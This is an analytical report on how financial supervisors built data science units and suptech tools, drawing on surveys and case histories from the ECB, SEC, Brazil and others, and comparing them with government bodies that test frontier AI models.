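# What financial supervisors' technology units can teach governments that test AI models

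## Financial supervision, its technology, and government testing of AI models

Financial supervision is the continuing oversight of particular banks, insurers and other financial firms by public officials, who can demand information and use their judgement in acting on it. Since about 2010, many supervisory authorities, including central banks, have hired data scientists and built software to help with this work, with mixed results. Since 2023, several governments have also set up bodies to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These newer bodies have problems that financial supervisors have faced for much longer: finding scarce technical staff, getting tools that work, and seeing inside companies that know far more than they do.

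### What supervisors do

The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* describes how bank supervisors, called examiners in the United States, try to understand a bank's operations, its main risks and how well it manages them, and require it to fix what it does badly. Regulation is the separate job of writing the rules, such as how much capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) a bank must hold. Supervisors check that banks obey these rules, but they also deal with problems the rules don't cover. For example, a bank can lend far too much to a single industry without breaking any rule, and supervisors have to notice and object.

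In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills reduces supervision to two elements, both from banking: strong powers to gather information, and discretion in acting on it. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview staff at every level and examine new products before they reach the market. If they dislike what they find, they can first raise it privately with the firm, then escalate. Wills accepts that this discretion has drawbacks. Officials can use it arbitrarily, firms may not know what will satisfy them, and supervisors can become too deferential to an industry that pays much better than the state (a mild form of regulatory capture).

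Financial supervision runs in a cycle, which Chiu and Prenio (2026) describe in *High expectation but low integration?*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, an arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that advises supervisors around the world. Officials plan their work around their priorities and staff. They analyse a firm's risks, check its compliance, compare it with its peers and form a view. They put their findings to the firm before deciding what to do, and the two sides may agree on an action plan, which the supervisor then monitors. What officials learn at any stage can change the next supervisory plan.

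Much of financial supervision is done off-site, by reviewing what firms report. On-site work means going into a firm's records, systems and meetings to gather evidence. US regulators must carry out at least one full on-site examination of each bank every 12 months, or every 18 for some smaller banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators*. Examiners choose what to look at mostly by the bank's known and potential risks, the San Francisco Fed explains, so off-site work helps them decide what to examine on-site.

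On-site inspections can be very detailed. *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) describes Italian inspections in which officials could read a bank's correspondence with a borrower to check whether the bank had reported the loan honestly. The average inspection took a team 66 days. No authority can inspect every bank this closely all the time, which largely explains the appeal of software that shows supervisors where to look.

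### From spreadsheets to language models

Suptech, short for supervisory technology, means the software and data methods that an authority uses to oversee firms. A suptech unit is a team inside the authority that builds, buys and spreads these tools. The word "suptech" dates only from 2017 (Prenio 2024, *Peering through the hype*), but supervisors in rich countries were already using software in the 1990s to track banks' financial ratios between inspections.

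*The suptech generations* (2019), a Financial Stability Institute paper, used "suptech" more narrowly, only for tools that use big data or AI. Authorities themselves were unsure which tools qualified. When they were asked about their suptech projects for the paper, around a tenth of the answers described ordinary IT upgrades, according to BFA Global's *The Emergence of 'SupTech'*, written by one of the paper's authors. Any count of suptech tools therefore depends a good deal on whose definition is used.

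The 2019 paper sorted supervisors' technology into four generations, and Chiu and Prenio revised the scheme in 2026.

| Generation | 2019 scheme: how the authority handles data | 2026 scheme: how far its systems connect |
|---|---|---|
| First | Staff type figures into spreadsheets, spot-check them and produce static reports | Letters, phone calls and paper files |
| Second | Web portals and automatic checks replace some of the manual steps | Email, Excel trackers and separate applications |
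| Third | Larger, more detailed and more frequent data feed predictive statistics | Related systems connect, so that reported data flow straight into risk analysis |
| Fourth | AI, such as machine learning, works on top of those data | Every system draws on one shared body of information about each firm |

In 2019 an authority reached the most advanced generation of supervisory technology by using AI, but in 2026 it does so by connecting its systems. The change reflects some disappointment with tools that specialists built for a single issue without asking how supervisors would use them in their daily work. An authority can have a sophisticated model and still keep its most important exchanges with a bank in one official's inbox. Chiu and Prenio treat the generations as a continuum, and one authority can be in several at once.

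Machine learning still has some solid uses in supervision. Prenio describes a tool that checks a small lender's whole loan book for loans the lender has put in the wrong risk class, which supervisors could otherwise do only slowly or by sampling. Another tool reads questionnaires from people whom banks want to appoint as directors and highlights possible problems. When generative AI arrived, authorities began to try out chatbots that find and summarise regulations, and assistants that let supervisors search a database in ordinary language. Expectations are high. In a June 2026 speech, the Swiss supervisor FINMA suggested that the real revolution was now happening in supervision, not in finance (*Point Zero Forum*, 2026). But measurements of what suptech achieves are harder to find.

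### One alert, from data to decision

Since the end of 2010, Brazil's central bank has run an application that monitors banks and other lenders between on-site inspections, which take place every one to three years. Degryse and colleagues, one of whom works at the central bank, obtained the application's records.

The process starts with the reports that institutions send in, including the balance-sheet files that the law requires every month or quarter. The application checks the data for consistency and then makes three kinds of comparison. It sets an institution against its own past, so a capital buffer that has shrunk for several months can raise an alert even while it stays above the legal minimum. It sets the institution against similar ones, which would expose a fall in profits that its peers do not share. And it looks for figures that do not add up, such as branch deposits whose sum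 differs from the total that the parent bank reported. (These examples are hypothetical, because the central bank keeps the real triggers confidential.)

The alert goes to analysts in a monitoring department. They write up the concern and any research into it, then formally notify one of three supervisory departments: one for banks, one for cooperatives and non-banks, and one for conduct. Supervisors there collect more information from the institution and choose a response, which can range from an email to an on-site visit. Half of the institutions resolved the matter within about 25 days.

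Between 2010 and 2022 this process led to supervisory action at 204 of the 1,285 lenders in the study. Degryse and colleagues used difference-in-differences, comparing how each affected lender changed after its first supervisory action with how unaffected lenders changed over the same period. In the two years after the action, affected lenders recognised about 20% more problem loans and set aside more money against losses. They also cut their riskiest borrowers' credit ratings, bringing them closer to the ratings other lenders already gave the same firms, which suggests that their earlier reports had been too optimistic. Compared with their lending to sounder firms, they lent about 5% less to firms already behind on payments and charged those firms interest rates about 10% higher. Their capital ratios and overall lending showed no significant change.

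These effects are large for emailed alerts that bring no fine or publicity and do not oblige a bank to raise capital. Degryse and colleagues attribute them to moral suasion, in which a bank becomes more careful after learning what the supervisor thinks and how much the supervisor can see. In support, they found stronger effects where more experienced supervisors had handled the case.

That last finding also makes it hard to say how much of the effect comes from the software. De Jonghe (2024), who discussed the study at a European Central Bank conference, suggested comparing the results with alerts that supervisors did not act on and with supervisory actions that no alert had prompted. Without those comparisons, the study cannot separate the effect of an alert from that of the supervisor's response. The alerts were also not random. The affected lenders were larger and had thinner capital than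 the others, although the results held when Degryse and colleagues matched them with similar lenders. The safest reading is that an alert works when it reaches a competent official who can follow it up.

### How governments test AI models

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. An evaluation done before the developer releases the model is called a pre-deployment test. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in its first year, describes several kinds of evaluation. The quickest are automated sets of questions, with another AI model grading the answers against experts' marking schemes. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a longer task, often to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, which makes success easy to score. In red teaming, experts probe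 the model by hand. The slowest tests compare people who have the model's help with people who have only, say, an internet search.

In a 2026 evaluation, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which stay on their developers' computers. It found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. When a new closed model turns out to be good at hacking, this lag gives officials perhaps half a year of warning before anyone can download a similar model and run it without a developer monitoring its use.

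A good result does not certify that a model is safe. In its first year, the institute thought the science was too young for that, partly because testers may not find everything a model can do. That limitation still matters when interpreting any evaluation. Someone with more time, better prompts or extra software might uncover more, so a low score on a dangerous skill is weaker evidence than a high one.

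The three main AI testing bodies differ in their legal position.

The British government founded the **UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI)** in November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, within its science and technology department. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a parliamentary report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of such a power as a gap. In October 2026 the government proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

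**CAISSI** is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a remit based on voluntary agreements with developers, with no power to compel them.

The EU AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine the provider. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these powers were to start in August 2026.

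### Reading reports and testing products

Most suptech analyses data that firms report about themselves, while an AI testing body tests the product. Brazil's central bank can watch more than a thousand lenders at once because the law requires them all to report in a standard form, but it will miss anything that doesn't show up in the figures. An AI tester can check a model's behaviour directly instead of relying on the developer's account. But a test covers one model at one time and reveals little about the company, including how it trains its systems and what unreleased systems it runs internally. Wills wants supervisors of AI developers to have this inside view of the company.

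The closest financial counterpart to an AI evaluation is therefore the supervisor's review of banks' internal models, along with the supervisor's own stress tests, rather than the early-warning system. An internal model is a bank's own statistical model of its risks, which supervisors may let it use to set its capital. A stress test estimates a bank's losses and capital in a hypothetical severe downturn. An official who reviews an internal model is in much the same position as an AI tester, because both examine a complicated model whose maker understands it better and would like it to pass. But a bank's model predicts events such as defaults, so supervisors can eventually check its predictions against what happened. For a test of whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon, there will hopefully be no such outcome to check against.

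How far the experience of finance can guide AI testing bodies depends on four things. The first is whether a public body can hire people who understand the technology, and keep them and their independence when the firms they oversee pay more. The second is tools, particularly whether the people who need them use them. Prenio describes a program for analysing the minutes of banks' board meetings that supervisors could not run themselves. They had to take the minutes to a separate data unit, and the program never became part of their work. The third is what officials can see, and whether they are entitled to see it or rely on firms' goodwill. The fourth is whether findings lead to action. In Brazil, an alert ends up with a department that has authority over the bank. In Britain, the parliamentary committee counts a "power to stop" among the things still missing, so a developer can release a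 model even after testers report problems with it.

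## Surveys of financial authorities: who uses supervisory technology and what holds it back

Surveys are the broadest evidence on whether supervisors use the tools that their authorities build. The largest come from the Cambridge SupTech Lab, a group at the University of Cambridge that has surveyed authorities around the world every year since 2022. The lab also trains officials and helps authorities develop prototypes, so it has some interest in seeing supervisory technology spread. The Financial Stability Institute's smaller surveys give more detail on what happens to tools once authorities have them.

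"Adoption" in these surveys can mean that an authority has a project under way, has a tool in operation, or relies on the tool when deciding what to do about a bank. The number of authorities falls sharply from each stage to the next, and the most quoted figures are for tools in operation.

### How many authorities have a live tool

*State of SupTech Report 2023* (di Castri, Grasser and Ongwae, 2023) surveyed 64 authorities and found that 59% used at least one suptech application. The final version of Cambridge SupTech Lab's *State of SupTech Report 2024* covers 139 authorities in 100 countries, up from 127 authorities in an early summary. CGAP, a think tank housed at the World Bank, reports results from the 2025 survey in its July 2026 brief, *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*.

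| Survey | Authorities that answered | With a live tool, advanced economies | With a live tool, emerging economies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 50% | 31% | 19 points |
| 2023 | 64 | 79% | 54% | 25 points |
| 2024 (early summary) | 127 | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| 2025 | 120 in emerging economies alone | 85% | 53% | 32 points |

In emerging economies, the share of authorities with a live tool has hardly changed since 2023, but the year-to-year changes are not very reliable. The 2023 averages imply that only about a dozen respondents came from advanced economies, so a single authority could shift that group's figure by around 8 points. In 2024 the Lab narrowed its definition of suptech to the most advanced tools, which by itself would lower the numbers. The 2022 figures are also inconsistent, since the overall rate that di Castri and colleagues give, 54%, is higher than the rate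 for either group.

It is also unclear whether poorer countries are catching up. The final 2024 report put the gap at 14 points, according to Starling Insights' *The State of SupTech 2024* (2025). Wellington and Resch (2025), in *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers*, write that emerging economies' growing use of suptech is helping to close it. But the 2025 figures in the CGAP brief put the gap at 32 points, the widest yet. (The brief's summary presents these as figures for AI-powered suptech, while its main text applies them to suptech in general. The main text is almost certainly right, because the same brief has only 30% of emerging-economy authorities piloting AI tools or deploying them on a limited basis.)

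Another popular statistic is the number of authorities worldwide with a live tool, which was 54 in 2022, 171 in 2024 and 197 in 2025. Much of this growth probably comes from the Lab hearing from more authorities. In its early summary for 2024, the Lab counted 164 authorities with live tools, but only 127 had answered that year's survey, so the total must also draw on other information. The country totals are odd too. They rose by 33 between 2024 and 2025, from 107 to 140, but 26 more authorities could add at most 26 countries unless some of the earlier authorities dropped out.

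### From a project to daily use

In the 2023 Cambridge survey, 81% of authorities had some suptech initiative and 59% had a live tool, so more than a quarter of those with an initiative had nothing running. Tools against money laundering show a similar pattern. A European Banking Authority survey of EU supervisors found that nearly half of the such tools it identified were in production, according to Cambridge SupTech Lab's *The SupTech Pulse bi-weekly newsletter 14*.

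For AI, the drop is much steeper. *Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025), a BIS working paper, analyses data from the 2024 Cambridge survey. Of the 76 authorities that answered the survey's optional questions on AI, 26 were researching or piloting the technology and only five had fully deployed a tool. According to National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds*, a later Cambridge survey of 130 regulators found that 40% were still exploring AI and 2% had reached the most advanced stage. Among financial firms, 40% had reached one of the two most advanced stages.

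It is harder to measure how much supervisors rely on a tool than whether they have deployed it. In a 2023 survey of 50 authorities by the Financial Stability Institute and the BIS Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks, only a few reported that supervisory technology (suptech) had become integral to their supervision. In 2025 a survey by the trade publication Central Banking found that 21 of 33 supervisory institutions used suptech. The percentages in its article *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation* work out to 20 of those 21 using it to collect and check data and 17 using it to analyse data. Tools that clean up incoming reports are valuable, but they change little about how supervisors judge a bank.

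The 2026 survey by Chiu and Prenio comes closest to measuring reliance, because it covers whether an authority's systems are connected. When they are, a risk model's warning can appear where supervisors plan their work and record their findings. Forty-three authorities answered between February and April 2026. Eight had connected all four functions in the survey (data collection, risk assessment, compliance checks and workflow), 15 had connected two or three, and 20 had connected none.

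Even these figures may overstate the use of supervisory technology, because the respondents were members of the Institute's informal suptech network and presumably more interested in the subject than most. Half of the emerging-economy respondents and under a quarter of the advanced-economy ones had no connected systems, which accounts for only about 14 of the 20 respondents without them. Six respondents did not name their institution, and by subtraction most or all of those six had no connected systems either. The authorities furthest behind therefore seem to have been the least willing to identify themselves, and others may not have answered at all.

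An AI testing body should find it easier to get its tools used, since the people who write its evaluations usually run them too. It will probably face a similar problem later, when testers hand their results to officials who did not design the test and must decide how to respond.

### What authorities say about the benefits

Authorities that use suptech generally say it works. In 2024, 82% of respondents called it effective in helping them detect and reduce risks, and 77% said the same about improving the accuracy of their data. But senior staff typically fill in the survey, and some of them will have sponsored the projects they are rating, which makes them unlikely to report that the money was wasted.

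The answers also change too much from year to year to be a good measure of performance. The Lab noted in 2024 that authorities in emerging economies reported stronger results than those in advanced ones. A year later, only 62% of emerging-economy authorities said that suptech had improved their detection and reduction of risks. A different mix of respondents or a change in the question is a more likely explanation than the tools becoming so much worse in a year.

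### What holds authorities back

The Cambridge surveys give percentages for several obstacles, though not the same ones each year.

| Reported obstacle | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of data science or analytics skills | 73% | 63% | 40% (emerging economies) |
| Lack of IT skills or capacity | 69% | 60% | 41% (emerging economies) |
| Tight budgets | – | 51% | 60% (emerging), 36% (advanced) |
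| Poor coordination with other agencies over their data | – | 48% | – |
| Procurement | – | 44% | 39% |
| No dedicated suptech budget | – | 32% | 36% |
| Unsupportive culture | – | – | 40% (emerging), 32% (advanced) |

A lack of skills topped the list of obstacles in both 2023 and 2024, even though around two thirds of authorities already ran training programmes. *Smart supervision* (2025), a Financial Stability Institute paper that builds on another survey of authorities, recommends that authorities define the technical skills each role needs, train people to fill the gaps and assess whether the training worked. The assessment matters because high attendance at courses is weak evidence that supervisors can question a model's output.

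In 2024, 58% of authorities in advanced economies complained about procurement, compared with 39% in emerging economies. The Lab suggests that longer and more complex buying rules in advanced economies may be the reason. An even larger share of suptech vendors, 87% of the 23 in the 2024 survey, called procurement a barrier to doing business with authorities, up from 67% of vendors in 2022.

Chiu and Prenio asked respondents to choose the three main challenges their authorities face when connecting their tools. The most common answers were outdated infrastructure, existing systems that cannot exchange data, and poor data quality, each picked by over 40%. In interviews, however, officials at eight authorities talked more about people and suppliers. Good supervisors tend to be sceptical and averse to risk, which is useful when they question a bank but makes them slow to trust a new tool. They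 are slower still if they think a vendor who knows little about supervision chose it.

Several authorities also seem to be buying the same vendor's product. Chiu and Prenio point out that this exposes the authorities to the same kind of dependence on a single supplier that they warn banks about.

Legal concerns are the most common barrier to AI tools. In 2024, more than 60% of respondents named data protection, privacy and governance as barriers, and 54% named skills. Such obstacles can keep AI out of core work altogether. CGAP cites a World Bank survey of 27 authorities in emerging economies, where none of the 17 African authorities had yet used AI-powered suptech for core supervision. Richer authorities have related concerns. Structured Retail Products' *Iosco highlights expanding role of supervisory technology* describes a June 2026 survey of securities regulators in 49 jurisdictions,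 whose main worries were cyber risks, funding gaps and skills shortages.

Not every authority without advanced systems is being held back, though. Among those in Chiu and Prenio's survey that had no connected systems or no plans for them, about two thirds thought that their separate tools already met their needs. A small authority that oversees a few dozen firms may well be right that a spreadsheet and a telephone are enough. A quarter said that integration was not a priority, and none cited the budget. In the Cambridge surveys, by contrast, half or more of the respondents cited a lack of money, but the Cambridge question was about obstacles to suptech in general, while Chiu and Prenio's was about reasons for not connecting systems.

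### Strategies, units and the number of tools

*Making suptech work* is the first cross-country statistical study of why some authorities deploy more suptech than others. Gambacorta and colleagues used the 2024 Cambridge data. After they removed implausible answers and authorities that lacked matching International Monetary Fund country data, 112 authorities remained, about two thirds of them in emerging economies. The questionnaire listed 104 possible uses of suptech, such as spotting insider trading or analysing consumer complaints. For each, authorities reported whether they had a proof of concept (an early test of feasibility), a working prototype or a deployed tool.

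The authorities reported an average of 6.9 deployed tools, 4.7 proofs of concept and 2.8 prototypes, but many had none, while one had 45 deployed. Ordinary regression works poorly on such skewed data, so the researchers used a hurdle model, which analyses whether an authority has any tools separately from how many it has.

The first stage estimates the chance that an authority has any tools. The model combines the authority's size, type and region and the development of its country's financial system into a single score, *s*. It then converts the score into a probability with the formula e^*s* ÷ (1 + e^*s*), which always gives a number between 0 and 1.

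The second stage looks only at authorities that have cleared this hurdle and estimates how many tools they have. It uses a negative binomial distribution, which suits counts that vary widely. The expected count depends on the characteristics from the first stage plus some new ones, including the authority's strategies and whether it has a suptech unit. Because the first stage has already dealt with the zeros, the model removes zero from the distribution and scales up the other probabilities to fill the space:

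- Probability of no tools = π
- Probability of *y* tools = (1 − π) × f(*y*) ÷ (1 − f(0)), for *y* = 1, 2, 3 and so on

Here f(*y*) is the ordinary negative binomial probability of *y* tools. As an invented example, suppose an authority has a 30% chance of having no tools, f(0) is 20% and f(5) is 8%. The authority's chance of having exactly five tools is then 0.7 × 0.08 ÷ 0.8, or 7%.

In the first stage, authorities that only supervise were about 23 percentage points more likely than central banks to have deployed a tool, although the evidence is statistically weak. Gambacorta and colleagues suggest that supervision has to compete with a central bank's other functions for resources.

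The clearest result, from the second stage, is that authorities with a dedicated suptech unit, about half of the sample, had 6.5 more deployed tools than otherwise similar authorities without one (with a margin of error from roughly 2.5 to 10.5). They also had 3.8 more proofs of concept. Whether an authority otherwise organised its suptech work centrally or left it to individual departments made no clear difference to the number of deployed tools.

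The most quoted result concerns three institution-wide strategies, one each for digital transformation, data governance (rules on the quality, security and use of data) and suptech. Authorities with all three had about 20 more applications, according to the paper's summary, and 24.3 more deployed tools in the detailed estimates. They also reported 1.4 fewer obstacles. But each strategy on its own was associated with eight or nine fewer deployed tools. Gambacorta and colleagues conclude that the strategies work only in combination.

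There are good reasons not to take the figure of 20 literally. Only 29 authorities had a suptech strategy, so at most 29 had all three strategies, and the margin of error on the 24.3 runs from about 8 to 40. The 24.3 is also the estimate for a three-way interaction, meaning the extra effect of having all three strategies beyond what the single strategies and pairs predict. Adding up all seven estimates, as one would in a simple linear model, gives about 47 extra tools, which is more than any authority in the sample had. The "tools" are uses ticked on a list of 104, so one good data platform could account for several.

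### Cause or correlation

Even exact numbers would not show that an authority could get more tools by writing three strategies. The data come from a single survey, so they cannot show whether the tools or the strategies came first. An authority with a dozen tools may set up a unit to look after them. Authorities may also tend to write their first strategy when they have few tools and want more, which would explain the negative results for single strategies.

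Another factor could also explain both the strategies and the tools. The model controls for staff numbers, which the researchers took from LinkedIn, but not for the technology budget or senior management's enthusiasm. A determined governor with a large budget might well create a unit, commission all three strategies and pay for 20 tools. Gambacorta and colleagues assume that suptech adoption does not influence the characteristics in their first stage. This is reasonable for an authority's region or type, but much harder to defend for the units and strategies in the second stage.

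A suptech unit could also increase the number of tools an authority reports without changing how many it has. Someone who runs such a unit probably keeps a list of the authority's tools, while an official at an authority without one might forget many of them when filling in the questionnaire.

Chiu and Prenio found a similar pattern in 2026. About two thirds of the authorities with connected systems had all three strategies, compared with 40% of the others. This makes the association more believable, but as evidence of a cause it has the same weakness. A better test would follow authorities over several years and compare those that set up a unit with similar ones that did not, much as Degryse and colleagues did with Brazilian lenders.

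The result for units still seems more useful than the result for strategies to a government deciding how to organise technical work. It is more precise and has a plausible explanation, since somebody has to build and maintain the tools. But a survey of this kind counts a program nobody uses the same as Brazil's early-warning application.

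## Case histories: how six authorities built data science teams

In surveys, authorities with a suptech unit report more tools, but the surveys don't show how such a unit gets started or wins over supervisors who have managed without one. Histories of particular authorities are better evidence on that. This section covers the European Central Bank (ECB), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the central banks of Brazil, Britain, Singapore and the Philippines.

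Most accounts of these teams come from the authorities themselves, or from articles and awards that rely on what officials said. Authorities like to write about the tools they are proud of and rarely name those they abandoned. Their accounts can show that an arrangement is workable, in what order an authority did things and sometimes what it paid, but not how often the arrangement fails, because most authorities where it failed have published nothing about it.

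### The European Central Bank

The ECB supervises the euro area's largest banks together with national supervisors. In 2020 it created a division for technology and innovation within banking supervision, Supervisory Board member Machado (2025) said in a speech, *Artificial intelligence and supervision*. The decision came from the ECB's leadership, and Elizabeth McCaul, another board member, gave the reasons in a 2024 profile, Central Banking's *Digital transformation award*: supervisory technology (suptech) was becoming more prominent, and supervisors had a very large number of tasks, data and processes to handle. They also had to do this with fixed resources (Vero, 2024, *The use of AI technology for banking supervision*).

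The ECB chose a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which supervisory departments (the spokes) bring their problems to a central innovation hub. Machado says that the ECB collected more than 100 ideas, grouped them and started with those that promised real benefits. Teams of supervisors and IT specialists then built the tools. National supervisors lent the ECB many of the team members for six to 12 months, usually without requiring them to move to Frankfurt. By November 2024 the ECB had set up a similar scheme for generative AI, with 11 people spending at least half of their working time on it.

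By early 2024 the hub had released 14 tools. The best known is Athena, which searches and analyses supervisory documents, bank documents and news. *Benefits from advanced technology infrastructure in supervision* (Hoppe, 2025) describes how inspectors use it. A bank under inspection hands over a large number of documents, often in its national language. Athena translates them into English, and the inspectors choose which ones to search and type in their questions. Athena answers from those documents and shows where each answer came from. The ECB newsletter article *Suptech* (2023) described question answering as still only planned, so the feature took less than two years to arrive.

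Another tool, Heimdall, translates and screens the questionnaires on proposed bank directors. Supervisors have had it since June 2022, but Hoppe writes that its use became widespread only in late 2023. The average assessment then fell from 109 days in 2023 to 97 days in 2024, and Hoppe attributes part of the drop to Heimdall. The timing is consistent with this, but there is no comparison group, and a change in the mix of candidates or in the procedure could also explain the drop.

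The number of supervisors who use the ECB's tools is harder to establish. In a 2024 speech, the ECB said that over 3,500 colleagues had access to them. Central Banking reports that about 10,000 people are registered on the Virtual Lab, a shared platform for writing code and building prototypes, and that a little over 3,000 of them use it regularly. These figures include central bankers who don't supervise banks. Heimdall is meant for a few hundred specialists, as is Medusa, which checks reports on banks' internal models for consistency.

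McCaul acknowledged that some teams had taken up the tools enthusiastically while others doing similar work had held back. The ECB's response, set out in Vero's slides, includes usage targets for each tool, roadshows and "champions" who promote the tools to their colleagues. The need for champions suggests that staff were not yet using all the tools. The trade publication WealthBriefing drew a similar conclusion from an earlier ECB speech, commenting that the ECB seemed to have trouble convincing its own staff.

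Central Banking says that the ECB's hub tests ideas with the people who would use them and abandons those that don't work, but it doesn't name the abandoned ones. The figures of 100 ideas and 14 tools don't give a failure rate, because the ECB merged many of the ideas.

The ECB's success has also left it with many separate tools. Machado and Hoppe both describe plans for a "single supervisory cockpit", one screen from which supervisors can reach the main applications, alerts and data. The ECB is also merging the websites through which banks submit information, according to its annual report (ECB 2026). Chiu and Prenio's 2026 scheme includes the same move from individual tools to connected systems.

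### The US Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC, which oversees US securities markets, has had several data teams in different places. The first was its economic analysis division, created in September 2009, just after a senator asked the SEC to review how markets had changed, including the rise of high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* describes the division as an internal think tank. One of its early projects looked for hedge funds with suspicious returns, a warning sign that the SEC had missed in the Madoff fraud. The project led to eight enforcement actions, according to Private Banker International. The division also helped examiners decide where to spend their time, with a tool that compares each broker's risk with its peers'.

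The second effort followed the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The SEC could not easily reconstruct what had happened. The public record of US share trading, called the consolidated tape, covered trades and the best prices on offer but left out orders waiting at worse prices. Those orders matter in a crash because traders have only them to trade against once the best-priced orders are gone.

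The SEC bought a system called MIDAS from Tradeworx, a high-frequency trading firm. SEC's *MIDAS* (2024) explains that the system collects the detailed data feeds that each stock exchange sells, which few investors other than market makers and high-frequency traders use. It takes in about a billion records a day from 13 exchanges, each timed to a millionth of a second. Analysts can use it to reconstruct all the waiting orders for a stock at any moment, or to study thousands of stocks over several months.

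MIDAS was cheap and quick to set up. American Banker's *SEC to monitor stock markets in real time* puts the first-year award at $2.5 million and contrasts it with the billions that the SEC's chair had expected the industry's Consolidated Audit Trail to cost. That comparison overstates MIDAS's advantage, though, because the audit trail was also supposed to identify who placed each order. *Tradeworx Talks Market Structure* (Flanagan, 2014) reports that the SEC had MIDAS running in 2013.

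The SEC put a physicist, Gregg Berman, in charge of a data analysis office. WatersTechnology's *SEC Lines Up Analytics Firepower with Berman Hire* reports that the office was also trying to recruit Wall Street analysts for one- or two-year postings.

The third team, the Quantitative Analytics Unit, worked for the SEC's examiners, who inspect brokers and investment advisers. In the mid-2010s it grew from eight people to 16 in about six months, according to Bloomberg Law's *White*. Its own staff built the National Exam Analytics Tool (NEAT) in less than a year. Examiners had previously used ordinary business software to look at a limited selection of a firm's trades. The SEC's *Privacy Impact Assessment National Exam Analytic Tool (NEAT)* describes how examiners import a firm's trading records and client information, which NEAT converts to a standard form and helps them check for possible violations.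 The head of examinations could then warn firms that examiners were coming to look at their data and were "not sampling."

That quotation comes from the SEC Historical Society's *The Office of Compliance Inspections and Examinations (OCIE)*, which also describes how the SEC got its system for recording examinations. As late as 2008, examiners kept their work in notepads, folders and boxes. Around then, each regional office began to develop its own digital tools, and every office eventually adopted Chicago's version, called TRENDS. The other regions' work was partly wasted, but the SEC got to see several designs in use before choosing one.

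The SEC has since moved some way towards a central service. Its economic analysis division now has an office that develops AI-based analysis for teams across the agency, according to the SEC's *About the Division of Economic and Risk Analysis*.

### The Central Bank of Brazil

An official at Brazil's central bank says in an article by the software company Regnology (2026) that the bank's early-warning systems, in use since 2010, grew out of structured data it had gathered over many years from lenders, clearing houses and government sources. So the bank had good data well before it used much machine learning.

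More recently, it has experimented and then consolidated. In Central Banking's *Regtech and suptech in central banks 2026 case studies*, a sponsored series of interviews, officials describe a programme called S-Lab and other projects that tried out machine learning and trained supervisors to use it. They say they learned from the first pilots that many problems don't need purpose-built AI, and that buying a mature product is often cheaper than developing one. They still build their own tools where no suitable product exists, for example to combine confidential data from several sources.

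The central bank has also set up an innovation and technology committee, which collects departments' requests for suptech and looks for overlaps. Its officials now prefer one system that serves several departments, even if it costs more at first. One official proposed a data warehouse to replace several departmental "calculators" that had reached capacity. A lot of useful software in large organisations starts this way, as a tool written for a single team that comes to depend on it and eventually outgrows it.

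According to one official, a tool called Axis has reduced a year of manual tasks to a few days. This is a single example, and the official works for the authority that owns the tool.

### Britain, Singapore and the Philippines

The Bank of England formed a central team called Advanced Analytics in 2014, under Governor Mark Carney. The team did much research as well as practical work, including using machine learning to study the confidential letters that supervisors send to banks each year. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, now has its own division for regulatory technology and innovation. In FinTech Global's *How SupTech is transforming financial supervision in 2025* (2025), the division's head, Dane Whittleston, says that supervisors receive far more data than anyone can process. The aim is for AI to pick out what they most need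 to see, and he admits that there is still much to do.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, set up a Data Analytics Group in 2017. David Hardoon, the authority's first chief data officer, came from the private sector to lead it. The group had separate offices for managing data, for specialist analysis and for suptech. One of the authority's tools, Apollo, helps investigators of market manipulation by estimating how likely an expert would be to find a trading pattern suspicious. Such a tool saves experts time on cases they would have recognised, but it is less likely to find a kind of manipulation they would miss.

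The Philippine central bank began with donor funding, joining the RegTech for Regulators Accelerator in the late 2010s. BFA Global ran the accelerator with money from the Gates Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the US government's aid agency. One prototype let banks send reports straight from their own systems to the central bank's. Another was a chatbot that took consumers' complaints, and the central bank later opened a chatbot of this kind to the public. A reporting system is much harder to extend than a chatbot. A few volunteer banks can test it, but hundreds, many of them small and rural, must connect before it can replace the old reports, and grants for prototypes don't usually pay for that.

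### A central hub or specialists among the supervisors

A central hub can hire specialists whom no single department could justify hiring, and it can give everyone a good tool. The ECB had a strong reason to choose a hub because the national authorities it works with might otherwise each have built their own version of Athena. But a hub may build tools that supervisors don't want. According to FinTech Global's account of a 2025 panel of officials and researchers, successful projects are part of an authority's strategy, not side projects in an innovation lab. The ECB tried to avoid building unwanted tools by letting supervisors propose the problems and test the tools, but some teams were still hesitant.

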